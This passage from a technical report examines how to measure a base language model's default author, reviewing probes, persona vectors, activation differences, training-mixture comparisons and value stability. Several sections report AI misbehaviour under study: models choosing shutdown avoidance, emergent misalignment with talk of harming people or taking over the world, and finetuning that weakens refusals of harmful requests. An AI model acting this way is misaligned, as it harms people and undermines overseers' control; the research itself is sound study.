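A document with a reading of 0 then has a 10% chance of being by a doctor, and a document needs a reading of 2.2 for the chance to reach 50%. This is the right correction for estimating who wrote a real document, as long as the training texts left some doubt about their authors and each group writes the same way in both populations.

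The correction doesn't help measure a model's default. If the probe outputs 0 in a neutral context, the corrected figure is 10% only because someone chose 10% as the prior. The correction may also count the prior twice, because the probe's output may already include the model's own prior.

Whether it does depends on how much the training texts reveal about their authors. The two coins from the previous section (heads with probability 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, and a prior of 0.7 on A) illustrate this. Suppose a linear map can read the network's weight on A from its activations, including at the start of a sequence. Someone collects equal numbers of sequences from each coin and fits a straight line that predicts the coin (1 for A, 0 for B) from that weight.

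If the sequences are one flip long, the network's weight on coin A is 0.82 after heads and 0.44 after tails. In the balanced set, coin A produced two thirds of the heads and a quarter of the tails, so the fitted line maps 0.82 to 0.67 and 0.44 to 0.25. Before any flip, the network's weight on A is 0.70 but the line gives 0.53, so fitting it to balanced labels has removed most of the prior.

If the sequences are hundreds of flips long, the network is almost certain about the coin by the end. The weight it gives to A is near 1 for sequences from A and near 0 for those from B, whatever the prior was. The fitted line then returns the network's own weight, which is 0.70 at the start, so it would be a mistake here to add the correction for a true share of 0.7, ln(0.7/0.3) or about 0.85.

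| Sequences used to fit the line | Reading at the start | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| One flip each | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Hundreds of flips each | 0.70 | 0.84 |

If an author's true share is 10%, counting the prior twice would turn a correct reading of 10% into 1.2%. Applying the prior again is also a mistake if the probe was trained on data with natural proportions or fitted to an ideal observer's beliefs, because its reading already includes the prior.

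A probe meant to measure a default should learn from texts long enough to make the author obvious, and its readings should stay uncorrected. A straight-line fit is better than a logistic one here because a logistic probe becomes very steep when the classes are easy to separate, and turns moderate weights into values near 0 or 1. However, long texts make it easier for the probe to rely on vocabulary instead of the model's estimate of the author. Such a probe could classify finished documents perfectly but give a meaningless number in a neutral context, which is another reason to try the method first on a process with a known prior.

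### A default with no variable behind it

So far we have assumed that the network represents the author as a variable, but a default doesn't require one. In the example with three authors, the word "arrhythmia" had a probability of 0.0086 after an uninformative sentence. A network could compute this by weighting the possibilities that the author is a specialist, a journalist or a forum poster. It could also have learned 0.0086 directly, as the frequency of that word after similar sentences.

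Both networks would predict the same next word. If the second network matched the first on every opening, it could produce specialist texts 10% of the time without representing in advance that the author might be a specialist. It might start to represent a specialist once the context contained a few medical words. Its default would be stored in the weights as a large set of word frequencies, and even a perfect probe would not detect it in a neutral context.

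Steering doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a push toward "specialist" could make medical words more likely in both networks. Training two small networks on mixtures with different shares of specialists would be more informative. If their outputs in neutral contexts differ as expected but the probe's readings don't, the default isn't in the variable the probe measures.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

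There is good evidence that base models have directions for personal traits. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that makes its text more evil or more flattering, for example. The original method extracted these vectors from post-trained models by instructing them to behave in a certain way. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to base models and applied it to 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B, saved at different stages of pretraining.

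Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts described a person named Alex and a situation. For the evil vector, Alex intended to cause harm and had, for example, just found a neighbour's wallet. Contrasting prompts described a harmless Alex. The model wrote 100 continuations for each trait, and another language model discarded those that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of remaining text.

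Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. To test each vector, they steered the model on 20 neutral prompts, with ten continuations each, and had the judge rate the trait from 0 to 100.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector's effect levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector hardly worked even at the end. The model may represent the traits earlier, since the method can't extract a vector until the model writes coherent text. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the final post-trained model. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results, though its first available checkpoint was 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

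These results make it plausible that post-training selects from traits that a base model already represents. They give less support for using such vectors to measure anything, because a vector can be good enough for steering and still measure poorly. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But a unit vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction has a component of 0.95 perpendicular to it, so a reading along that vector could mostly reflect other things.

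The size of the effect also depends on the format of the text. For the final evil test, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from descriptions of Alex, from dialogue and from stories, and tried each on all three formats. Without steering, the average score was between 1.3 and 1.9.

| Vector taken from | Increase in descriptions | Increase in dialogue | Increase in stories |
|---|---|---|---|
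| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

All three vectors worked best on dialogue and worst on stories, so the type of text mattered more than the source of the vector. A 20-point increase in dialogue therefore can't be compared with a 6-point increase in a story.

Another problem is that Alex is a character, not the writer. The vectors show that the model represents traits of people in the text, but it may or may not represent the writer's traits in the same way. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, Danilov and colleagues found very little overlap between the features active when the model answered as an assistant and those active when it wrote stories, which suggests that the difference between character and writer could matter. To get a vector for cruel authors, one could contrast letters by cruel people with letters by kind people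 on the same subjects.

### The Assistant Axis in base models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates the usual assistant from other characters. They had post-trained models play 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and pirate, and collected 1,200 responses for each. They then averaged the activations over the responses that showed each role to get a vector for it. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average of the role vectors.

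To find out what this direction represents before post-training, Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. They used three openings about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to") and two about traits ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am"). The base model wrote 400 completions of up to 512 tokens for each opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into categories.

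Steering toward the assistant end made helpful human roles, such as therapists and consultants, more common. In both models, completions about religious or spiritual purposes became much less common. Completions of the trait openings used words like "friendly" and "kind" more often. Gemma's completions also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly builds on helpful, harmless human characters that base models already represent, and that it becomes associated with being an AI later.

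This shows what the direction promotes, but not which author the model assumes without steering. If steering raises the share of helpers by 20 percentage points, for example, the unsteered share could be 5% or 50%. Lu and colleagues have unsteered completions for comparison, but these came after phrases like "My job is to", which make writers who describe their work more likely.

The sign of a base model's projection onto the axis wouldn't identify the default author either. The axis comes from the difference between two averages in another version of the model, measured while it answered questions, so its zero has no particular meaning for a base model continuing a web page.

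The published categories also can't show whether steering a base model with an "assistant" direction made it speak as an AI more often. The ten labels for purpose include mental health, coaching, religion and service work, but none for an AI or a piece of software. A completion such as "My purpose is to process your requests" would presumably count as "other". AI speakers were probably not common, since Lu and colleagues chose the labels after summarizing the completions.

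Lu and colleagues also ran base Gemma on the role-play responses that the post-trained version had written, and computed the role vectors again. They describe the main directions in which the roles differed as "nearly identical" in the two models. On each of the first three directions, though, only three of the ten most extreme roles are the same, so the similarity must lie in the overall pattern. This suggests that base Gemma distinguishes the characters when it processes their words, but it doesn't show how often base Gemma would write as any of them.

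### Differences between two versions of a model

Comparing two versions of the same network partly solves the problem with the probe's zero point. A probe fitted separately to each version can absorb that version's prior, but subtracting one version's activations from the other's still shows a change in the prior. This works even at the start token, where each version has a single fixed activation vector. We can't train a probe on one fixed vector, but we can check whether the vector differs between versions.

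Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this approach on 33 models that had received extra training on a narrow subject. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, for example, and others to give bad medical advice. The researchers ran each model and its earlier version on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the narrow training, subtracted the activations in the middle layer, and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions.

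To interpret the average difference, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, and looked at which tokens became likely. For one of the cake models, the most likely token was "Culinary", with a probability of 0.52. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model and the kind of training. When they added the difference to the activations during generation, a request for a joke about a physicist produced text about baking.

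The researchers also gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent could ask the models five questions, and it identified at least the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions.

The difference was therefore readable before the text gave any reason to expect cakes or medicine, and it changed little between contexts. It was usually weaker at later positions but still present up to the 128th token.

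Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. The texts in each narrow training set all had the same subject, so the network could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along the difference vector with those of the earlier version. The models then predicted their narrow training data less well, as expected, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text.

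This is how one would expect a changed prior to behave. Expecting cake recipes improves predictions when every document is about cakes and worsens them on the rest of the web. A changed prior also fits the effect of mixing in other data. Adding even one ordinary text for every ten narrow ones weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer rose above the level for naming the general subject. For Llama 3.2 1B, though, the mixture also made the training less effective at instilling the false facts, so weaker learning may account for some of the weaker trace.

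A default from ordinary pretraining would be much harder to read this way. Most of the 33 models had been through post-training before the narrow training, and the narrow training covered far more uniform subjects than any web corpus does. When Minder and colleagues examined ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, they found little or no such trace. Failing to find a readable difference is therefore weak evidence that a model's default has stayed the same.

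They also decoded subjects, which don't identify the author, since many kinds of people write about a subject such as cakes. A test for authors could continue the pretraining of one base model on two sets of documents with the same topics but different writers. For instance, specialists could make up 10% of the writers in one set and 30% in the other, a difference of 1.35 in log-odds. If the default author is represented as a variable, the two models should differ along the specialist direction within the first few tokens of unrelated text, and the gap should grow as the shares move further apart.

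## Comparing the default with the training data

If a base model's default is a learned prior, it should resemble the mix of authors in its training text. Anyone with an open corpus can check this by labeling who wrote each document in a random sample, doing the same for texts the model writes from the start token, and comparing each kind of author's share in the two sets. The OLMo models suit this test because their developers publish both the models and their training corpora, called Dolma.

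The same labeller should label both the human and the generated text. If its error rates are the same on both, equal true shares give equal raw shares, even without a correction for labelling errors. But a real difference will look smaller than it is. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the raw difference is only 0.85 times the true difference.

### What to count in the corpus

At the start of a document, the right prior for an author type is its share of documents. If a prompt looks like the middle of a text, the share of tokens is a better guide, because writers of long documents should get more weight there. The two shares can differ a lot. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a corpus in which public-domain texts supply 74.3% of the tokens but only 36.0% of the documents, because they are on average about five times as long as the rest. Mansour and Heckel measured average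 lengths of 477 tokens in C4 and 1,235 in DCLM-Baseline, two filtered versions of the web. If a corpus took half its tokens from each, 72% of its documents would come from C4.

Repeated documents should count each time the model trains on them. If specialists write 2% of the distinct documents, but the developers repeat those four times and use everything else once, specialists write 7.5% of the documents in training. A document that is only given as context, and that the model isn't trained to predict, shouldn't count.

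The count also has to use the filtered data. *AboutMe* (2024) used people's descriptions of themselves on their websites to study which authors the usual filters keep. It found that quality filters favour content specific to some social roles over others. These descriptions are also a practical source of author labels for a corpus, although they only cover people who describe themselves.

Developers often finish pretraining with a shorter phase, called midtraining, on a different mix of sources, which makes the comparison harder. Suppose specialists write 10% of the documents in the main phase and 40% in a final phase that contains a tenth of all documents. Their overall share is 13%, but documents from the final phase may have more influence on the finished model, so a default between 13% and 40% could be a learned prior. It helps to measure the default at a checkpoint saved just before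 the final phase, where the predicted value is 10%.

### Comparisons of sources

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for types of author. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) comes close for one author variable, political opinion. It classifies the stances of documents in OLMo 3's training corpora and two other corpora, and reports results for the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models. But a document can contain a stance that its author doesn't share, as news reports often do.

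There are better comparisons for sources of text. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the training mixtures of open models from their output. They trained a classifier on documents from known sources and had each model write texts from neutral prompts. They then averaged the classifier's probabilities over those texts and corrected for labelling errors with the matrix method described earlier, while requiring that no share be negative.

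The overlap between each estimate and the documented mixture was 94.5% for OLMo-1B, 89.2% for OLMo-2 and 86.4% for OLMo-3. Overlap is 100% minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and documented percentages.

| Source | OLMo-1B, documented | OLMo-1B, estimated | OLMo-3, documented | OLMo-3, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 81.1% | 84.0% | 76.9% | 75.4% |
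| GitHub (code) | 13.4% | 12.9% | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.9% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| arXiv papers | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Books | 0.2% | 0.9% | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Wikipedia | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.04% | 8.3% |

When one source dominates, the overlap can be high even if the estimate is poor. Web pages make up 95.5% of OLMo-2's documented mixture, so a guess of 100% web pages would have scored 95.5%, better than the actual estimate. The estimates for small sources are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, which matters because most types of author would be small categories too. Some of these errors may come from the classifier, which was trained on a different corpus. Others may arise because technical reports usually count tokens, while the estimate gives each generated text the same weight.

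The choice of prompts also had a large effect. For OLMo-1B, the overlap was 94.5% with neutral prompts, 85.2% with conversational ones and 22.7% with expository ones. For another model, Amber, it was 91.5% with expository prompts and 78.9% with neutral ones. Anyone repeating this for authors should fix the prompts in advance, because choosing the ones that match the corpus best would bias the test toward finding a match.

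Categories that aren't distinct can ruin the comparison. When Luo and colleagues treated C4 and Common Crawl, the web archive that C4 comes from, as separate sources, the overlap for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 95.1% to 42.4%. "Journalist" and "blogger" might cause the same problem.

Mansour and Heckel tested whether a source that is missing from the training data is also missing from the output. They used a classifier with seven source labels to sort texts generated by a model trained on four of those sources. The classifier labelled hardly any texts as arXiv or Stack Exchange, two of the three sources missing from the model's training data. It labelled some Common Crawl texts as C4, the third missing source.

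Other studies report a looser kind of agreement. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) correlates the domains and linguistic features of models' free output with those of three open corpora. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) finds that word frequencies in samples from BERT, an older model, closely follow those in its training text. A correlation can be high even if the shares in the output differ from those in the corpus, and two very different sets of authors can use common words equally often.

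### Why the match need only be rough

A wrong default is cheap, because the text itself soon corrects it. Suppose two predictors know equally well how each type of author writes, and both update by Bayes' rule. One has the true prior p(a), and the other has a wrong prior q(a). For any document *x*,

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{\sum_a p(a)\,p(x \mid a)}{\sum_a q(a)\,p(x \mid a)} \le \max_a \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

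The logarithm of the left side is the second predictor's extra loss over the whole document. Suppose specialists have a true weight of 0.3 and the second predictor gives them 0.1, with the other authors' weights raised in proportion. The largest ratio of true weight to predicted weight is then 3, so the extra loss is at most ln 3, or about 1.1 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). For a 1,000-token document, that is at most about 0.0011 nats per token.

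The average cost is lower still, because the second predictor does slightly better on documents by everyone else. It is at most

$$\sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

| Weight given to specialists (true weight 0.3) | Highest possible cost for one document | Highest possible average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 nats | 0.03 nats |
| 0.1 | 1.10 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 0.01 | 3.40 nats | 0.78 nats |

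In the test by Peng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had a loss of 2.66 nats per token on educational web text, or 2,660 nats over 1,000 tokens. Correcting an error of 0.15 nats would reduce that total by about 0.006%.

By the same formula, if the OLMo-1B estimates were exactly the model's prior and the documented shares were shares of documents, the mismatch would raise the model's average loss by at most 0.15 nats per document. A model could therefore underestimate the share of arXiv papers by a factor of 25 and that of Stack Exchange by a factor of 36 with almost no increase in loss.

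Training can still correct the prior. All the extra loss from a wrong prior falls on the tokens before the author becomes clear, and the same small adjustment would reduce it in millions of documents. A small network trained on the two coins would probably learn its prior accurately. In a large model, this adjustment competes with many others that reduce the loss more, and a late change of sources may undo it. The bound also assumes that the network updates properly on evidence about the author. A network that responds too weakly would keep its wrong weights for longer, which would increase the loss and strengthen the training signal to correct them.

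A mismatch by a factor of two or three is therefore unsurprising in a model that only predicts text, and isn't by itself a sign of a network-level goal. The same bound implies that a goal that shifted the default this much would increase the training loss just as little, so training couldn't be relied on to remove it.

### Changing the mixture

Changing the training data and seeing whether the default changes too is more informative, because many errors in the measured level are the same before and after. Luo and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, in which toxic text replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training tokens. From the models' output, they estimated these shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. Each estimate is two or three points too high, but the estimated increase from the first model to the last is 14.8 points, close to the true 15.

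An experiment on authors could copy this design. The groups of documents would have to cover the same topics, because otherwise a change in topics might look like a change in authors.

### Source labels, and what happens without them

Another way to change the data is to label each document with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of every document for the first 90% of training. They trained the model to predict the document but not the label. For the last 10%, they trained it on documents without labels.

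The first phase teaches the model how each source writes, which is p(text | a) in the weighted sum, but gives it no practice in guessing the source with no evidence, which is p(a). The model should therefore do worse when the label is missing. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained only on labelled documents scored 28.8% without labels on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, while a normally trained model scored 42.7%. The missing prior could explain this gap, but so could the unfamiliar format, since the model had never seen a document without a label.

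The problem disappeared with the unlabelled final phase. The model averaged 56.7% over ten tasks, against 55.7% for normal training on the same amount of data. If the default for unlabelled text forms mainly in that last tenth of training, the mix of authors there matters more than the mix in the earlier data, but Gao and colleagues didn't vary the two mixes separately.

They did compare labelled and unlabelled output. They sampled 4,096 texts from each model with only the start token as context, sampled again with the Wikipedia label, and scored the texts with a classifier for toxic comments. The label lowered the average score for both models, more so for the one trained with labels. So the typical author a model assumes after the start token alone writes more toxic text than the model expects of Wikipedia. The scores themselves aren't a clean measure of the default, because they sampled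 at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9.

Labels also changed the quality of answers. On a common-sense test with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% with no label, 53.6% with the label of the message board 4chan, and 60.9% with the label of a trivia site. As with the chess models, the network can perform better than it does under the default author.

Replacing the domains with scrambled codes worked too, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the labels' main role is to group documents by source. Broader groups may be less useful. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), full web addresses let a model reach the same average score with 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, while labels for quality, topic or format had no such effect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise finds that only fine-grained labels speed up training. Perhaps broad labels add little because the text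 reveals its topic within a sentence or two but takes longer to reveal who wrote it.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars and found that labels in the training data improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. A plausible reason is that a model trained with labels gets less practice at inferring the source from a few words. If so, measurements from neutral prompts, which are nearly always short, may not carry over from models trained with labels to models trained without them.

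### Adding texts about good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves when it takes the role of an AI. They compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model was trained on the ordinary data, and another on the same data with documents about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced a tempting choice. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

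The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the "article" questions, but none matched the "textbook" questions.

| Training data | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
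| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had a large effect, including on questions they weren't written for. The evidence for the negative ones is much weaker. Each question appeared with the options in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would score 50%. An increase from 45% to 51% could mean that the model expects worse behaviour from AIs, or just that it chooses more randomly. Each set of data also had only one training run.

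These figures describe the model's behaviour as an AI assistant, the role specified in the prompts, and not the author it assumes by default. Tice and colleagues define their "alignment prior" accordingly, as the distribution of good and bad behaviour when a base model acts as a particular persona. In this report's notation, they changed p(text | a) for one author type, the AI, and did not measure p(a). Someone could estimate p(a) for the AI by sampling from the start token of their released models and counting how many texts have an AI as their speaker. The same samples could be used to check whether the human authors have changed as well.

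When they added the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a further 1 billion tokens at the end, the base models' choices changed more than when the documents were present throughout training. The late versions used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so matching a corpus average that weights all documents equally would have produced a smaller change.

### A persona behind a special token

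Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added a new author to the corpus. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, and inserted a short comment, averaging 53 tokens, into about a tenth of the documents. In each comment, which follows a special "assistant" token, a first-person speaker considers the preceding text in light of a written list of values.

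There are two reasons to expect this new author to have little effect on text in which the token doesn't appear. First, the model was never trained to predict the special token, so it had no chance to learn when this author would appear. Second, according to the model card on Hugging Face, the researchers restricted attention and adjusted the position numbers so that a comment wouldn't change how the surrounding document continues. The new author's values could still spread to other authors because they all share the same weights.

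The main experiments don't settle this, because they test the assistant after post-training. Models that had seen the comments from the start of pretraining followed the list of values better and, on moral dilemmas that the training didn't target, chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than models that had seen the comments only in midtraining. When the researchers replaced the special token with the ordinary word "assistant" at test time, the models' resistance to harmful requests broke down, but their values hardly changed, so the values don't depend on that exact token. But these models were answering questions as an assistant, and post-training had taught them the persona, so the result doesn't show which author they assume for an ordinary web page.

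Two of the published base models allow a direct test because they were trained on the same documents in the same order, one with the comments and one without. A researcher could sample several thousand texts from each without the special token and compare how often each kind of author appears, and especially how often the texts make first-person moral judgments. If the frequencies match, the model trained with the comments has learned a new author without changing its default. If moralizing is more common across all kinds of authors in that model's texts, training on one speaker has also changed the others.

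### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, reported by Betley and colleagues in 2025. As Marks and colleagues describe it, a model trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also began to produce text about wanting to harm people or take over the world. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, which was last true in 1889.

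Neither result makes much sense as the learning of a skill. Both make sense if the training examples are evidence about who is speaking. Somebody who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious, and somebody who uses old bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century. On this reading, the model conditions on the training set *D* as if it were part of the context:

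$$p(a \mid D) \propto p(a) \prod_i p(d_i \mid a).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer has a 94.9% chance of being competent, a 5% chance of being careless and a 0.1% chance of being malicious, and that these three types leave an unexplained security hole in 1%, 20% and 50% of their answers, respectively. After one insecure answer, the probabilities become 47%, 50% and 3%. After ten in a row, the probability that the programmer is malicious is more than 99%. A malicious programmer would also give different answers to questions unrelated to code.

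This explains why changing the prompts can prevent the broad effect. When the user explicitly asks for insecure code, a competent programmer will write it too, so the examples no longer distinguish the three and the weights do not change. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same code with such requests do not become broadly misaligned.

Both experiments trained the assistant character in chats, so they don't show that the default author of ordinary documents would change in the same way. One could test this by fine-tuning a base model on insecure code files without chat formatting, then sampling from the start token and from neutral openings unrelated to programming. The activation differences in the previous section suggest that narrow training can leave a trace in unrelated text, but those traces revealed the subject of the training data rather than its author.

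### Where the comparison with conditioning breaks down

Conditioning is at best an approximation to fine-tuning. Under the formula, the order of the documents makes no difference. But the early and late versions in Minder and colleagues' experiment trained to predict the same tokens in a different order, and they ended up 19 points apart on the moral dilemmas. Late data do not always count more, either. They did in Tice and colleagues' base models, but in Minder and colleagues' experiment the values took hold better when training on them began early.

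The formula also has no learning rate. A thousand consistent examples should make a Bayesian predictor nearly certain of the author, but a real model may change only slightly if the training steps are small.

Some changes in the default after fine-tuning aren't inferences about an author. Minder and colleagues gave their post-trained models 60,000 further examples from a collection for teaching chemistry. On one set of plainly harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Chemistry lessons don't seem to be evidence of a speaker who helps with harmful requests, unless the reason is that a teacher answers every question. The models also lost the ability to answer with a single letter, which looks like ordinary forgetting. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2%. When a default moves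 after fine-tuning, a useful control is therefore to repeat the training with an equally large set of examples that implies nothing about the author. Only movement beyond that control can count as evidence that the model has inferred something about the author.

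## What a stable default can and cannot show

If a base model's default leans the same way in English and French, in recipes and court reports, and in plain text and code comments, then the lean belongs to the network and not to any author it predicts. This doesn't show that the network wants anything, because a learned prior would also be stored in the network's weights and apply to every document.

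### How to measure stability

A default is stable if an author type's share varies little between contexts, after subtracting the variation that random sampling produces within each context. Contexts can differ in language, genre, topic and format. Varying all four is useful because a default may hold across topics but change with format.

Suppose we draw *n* texts in each context *c* and find that a share $\hat p_c$ of them seem to come from specialists. The variance due to context is then approximately

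$$\tau^2 \approx \operatorname{Var}_c(\hat p_c) - \text{average of } \frac{\hat p_c(1-\hat p_c)}{n}.$$

With 400 texts per context and shares near 10%, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the measured shares have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard deviation due to context is √(2.5² − 1.5²) = 2 points.

It seems best to report τ itself. With large enough samples, a significance test will detect instability in almost any model, even if it is slight. The intraclass correlation, which is the variance between contexts divided by the total variance, can be small for yes-or-no labels even when the share varies a lot between contexts. If specialists write 5% of the texts in half of the contexts and 15% in the other half, the correlation is less than 0.03, although the share is three times as high in the second half.

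The measurement can also create or hide instability. The labeller in the earlier example reported a true share of 10% as 13.5%. If its sensitivity and specificity fell to 80% and 90% in Swahili, it would report the same true share as 17% there, so its error rates need to be checked in each language. Missing answers can make a model look more stable than it is. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the variation between random seeds from the variation between wordings, and treats the variation as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers; otherwise, a model that always refused would count as perfectly consistent.

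A model with a fixed prior over authors can still give them different probabilities in different contexts, because most contexts contain some evidence about the author. If specialists write 10% of the English documents in a corpus and 20% of the French ones, a perfect predictor's probability that the author is a specialist should be 10% when the text is in English and 20% when it is in French.

People usually want to explain how much a model favors a type of author relative to its training corpus. Suppose specialists account for about 10% of the English corpus and 20% of the French, while the model's shares are 15% and 28%. The model's log-odds for specialists then exceed those of the corpus by 0.46 in English and 0.44 in French, so the lean is almost constant even though the model's shares differ between languages.

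### Studies of values across contexts

Most of the published evidence concerns values and opinions, and most of it comes from post-trained models. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that included base models. The researchers had 21 models hold short simulated conversations about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess, then gave them a 40-item questionnaire that scores ten values, such as tradition and benevolence. They correlated each model's ranking of the ten values after one topic with its ranking after another. A correlation of 1 means that the topic made no difference to the ranking.

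With no character to play, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct scored 0.84 for stability and the base model Qwen-72B scored 0.73. The base version of LLaMA-2-70B scored only 0.17, against 0.47 for its chat version. Every tuned model was more stable than its base version, so at least some of the stability of assistants comes from post-training. People's value rankings at ages 20 and 28 correlate at 0.59, but Kovač and colleagues warn that comparing this figure with the models' scores favors the models, because eight years of life is a much bigger change than a conversation about chess.

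A low correlation across topics may mean that the topic changed the values LLaMA-2-70B expressed, or that its answers were mostly noise. Giving the questionnaire twice after the same topic would help distinguish the two. If those two runs correlated at only 0.20, correcting the 0.17 correlation across topics for noise would give 0.17/0.20 = 0.85, and the topic would hardly matter. A high correlation isn't always meaningful either. If each question has its own answer order but keeps that order across topics, a model that always picks the first answer will produce a perfectly stable set of values.

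Format seems to matter more than topic. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) reports correlations as low as 0.4 after simulated conversations on different topics and as low as 0.05 when the text format changed.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, compared the effect of changing the task with the effects of smaller changes. They had five post-trained models choose between pairs of countries on traits such as "better vibes", either in answer to a direct question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rewording the prompt did so in 3 of 30. Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about the number expected by chance at a 5% threshold.

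Their second experiment shows how much apparent stability depends on the level of detail. The models ranked 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and a nuclear war. The rankings from different tasks correlated at 0.96 on average, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied, and for the median pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The overall correlation is high partly because nearly any ranking puts saving lives above owing money. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) makes a similar point about judgements of stories, where correlations of 0.88 and 0.81 partly reflect structure that all the models and languages share.

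The bare question itself influenced the models' answers, so it was not a neutral baseline. All five models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more with the bare question than on average across tasks, and their reasoning became formal and essay-like. In the ranking experiment, the bare question was the second most unusual of the five contexts, after the Reddit post. An audit that used only bare questions, even with many rewordings, would have found a stable preference that doesn't hold in ordinary use.

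### The assistant in 31 languages

Changing the prompt's language is a demanding test of a stable default because it changes nearly every token. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the Political Compass test, which has an economic and a social scale, four times in each language. The correlation between the two scores across models and runs was 0.23 in English, 0.87 in Spanish and 0.93 in French. So language can affect which opinions go together, as well as the average opinion. The study sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which reduces variation between runs and so makes a shift between languages look larger by comparison.

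In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B, a post-trained model, separately in 31 languages. This axis is the direction in activation space that separates the model's usual assistant from other characters. The cosine between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and averaged 0.743.

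They also repeated the measurement within a language. Two English runs gave axes with a cosine of 0.969, and two Swahili runs gave 0.886. If the errors in the runs are independent, the cosine between the noise-free axes is

$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}} \approx 0.41,$$

so sampling noise explains very little of the difference. Errors in the translated prompts could explain more, because repeated runs share them, and no human speakers checked the translations.

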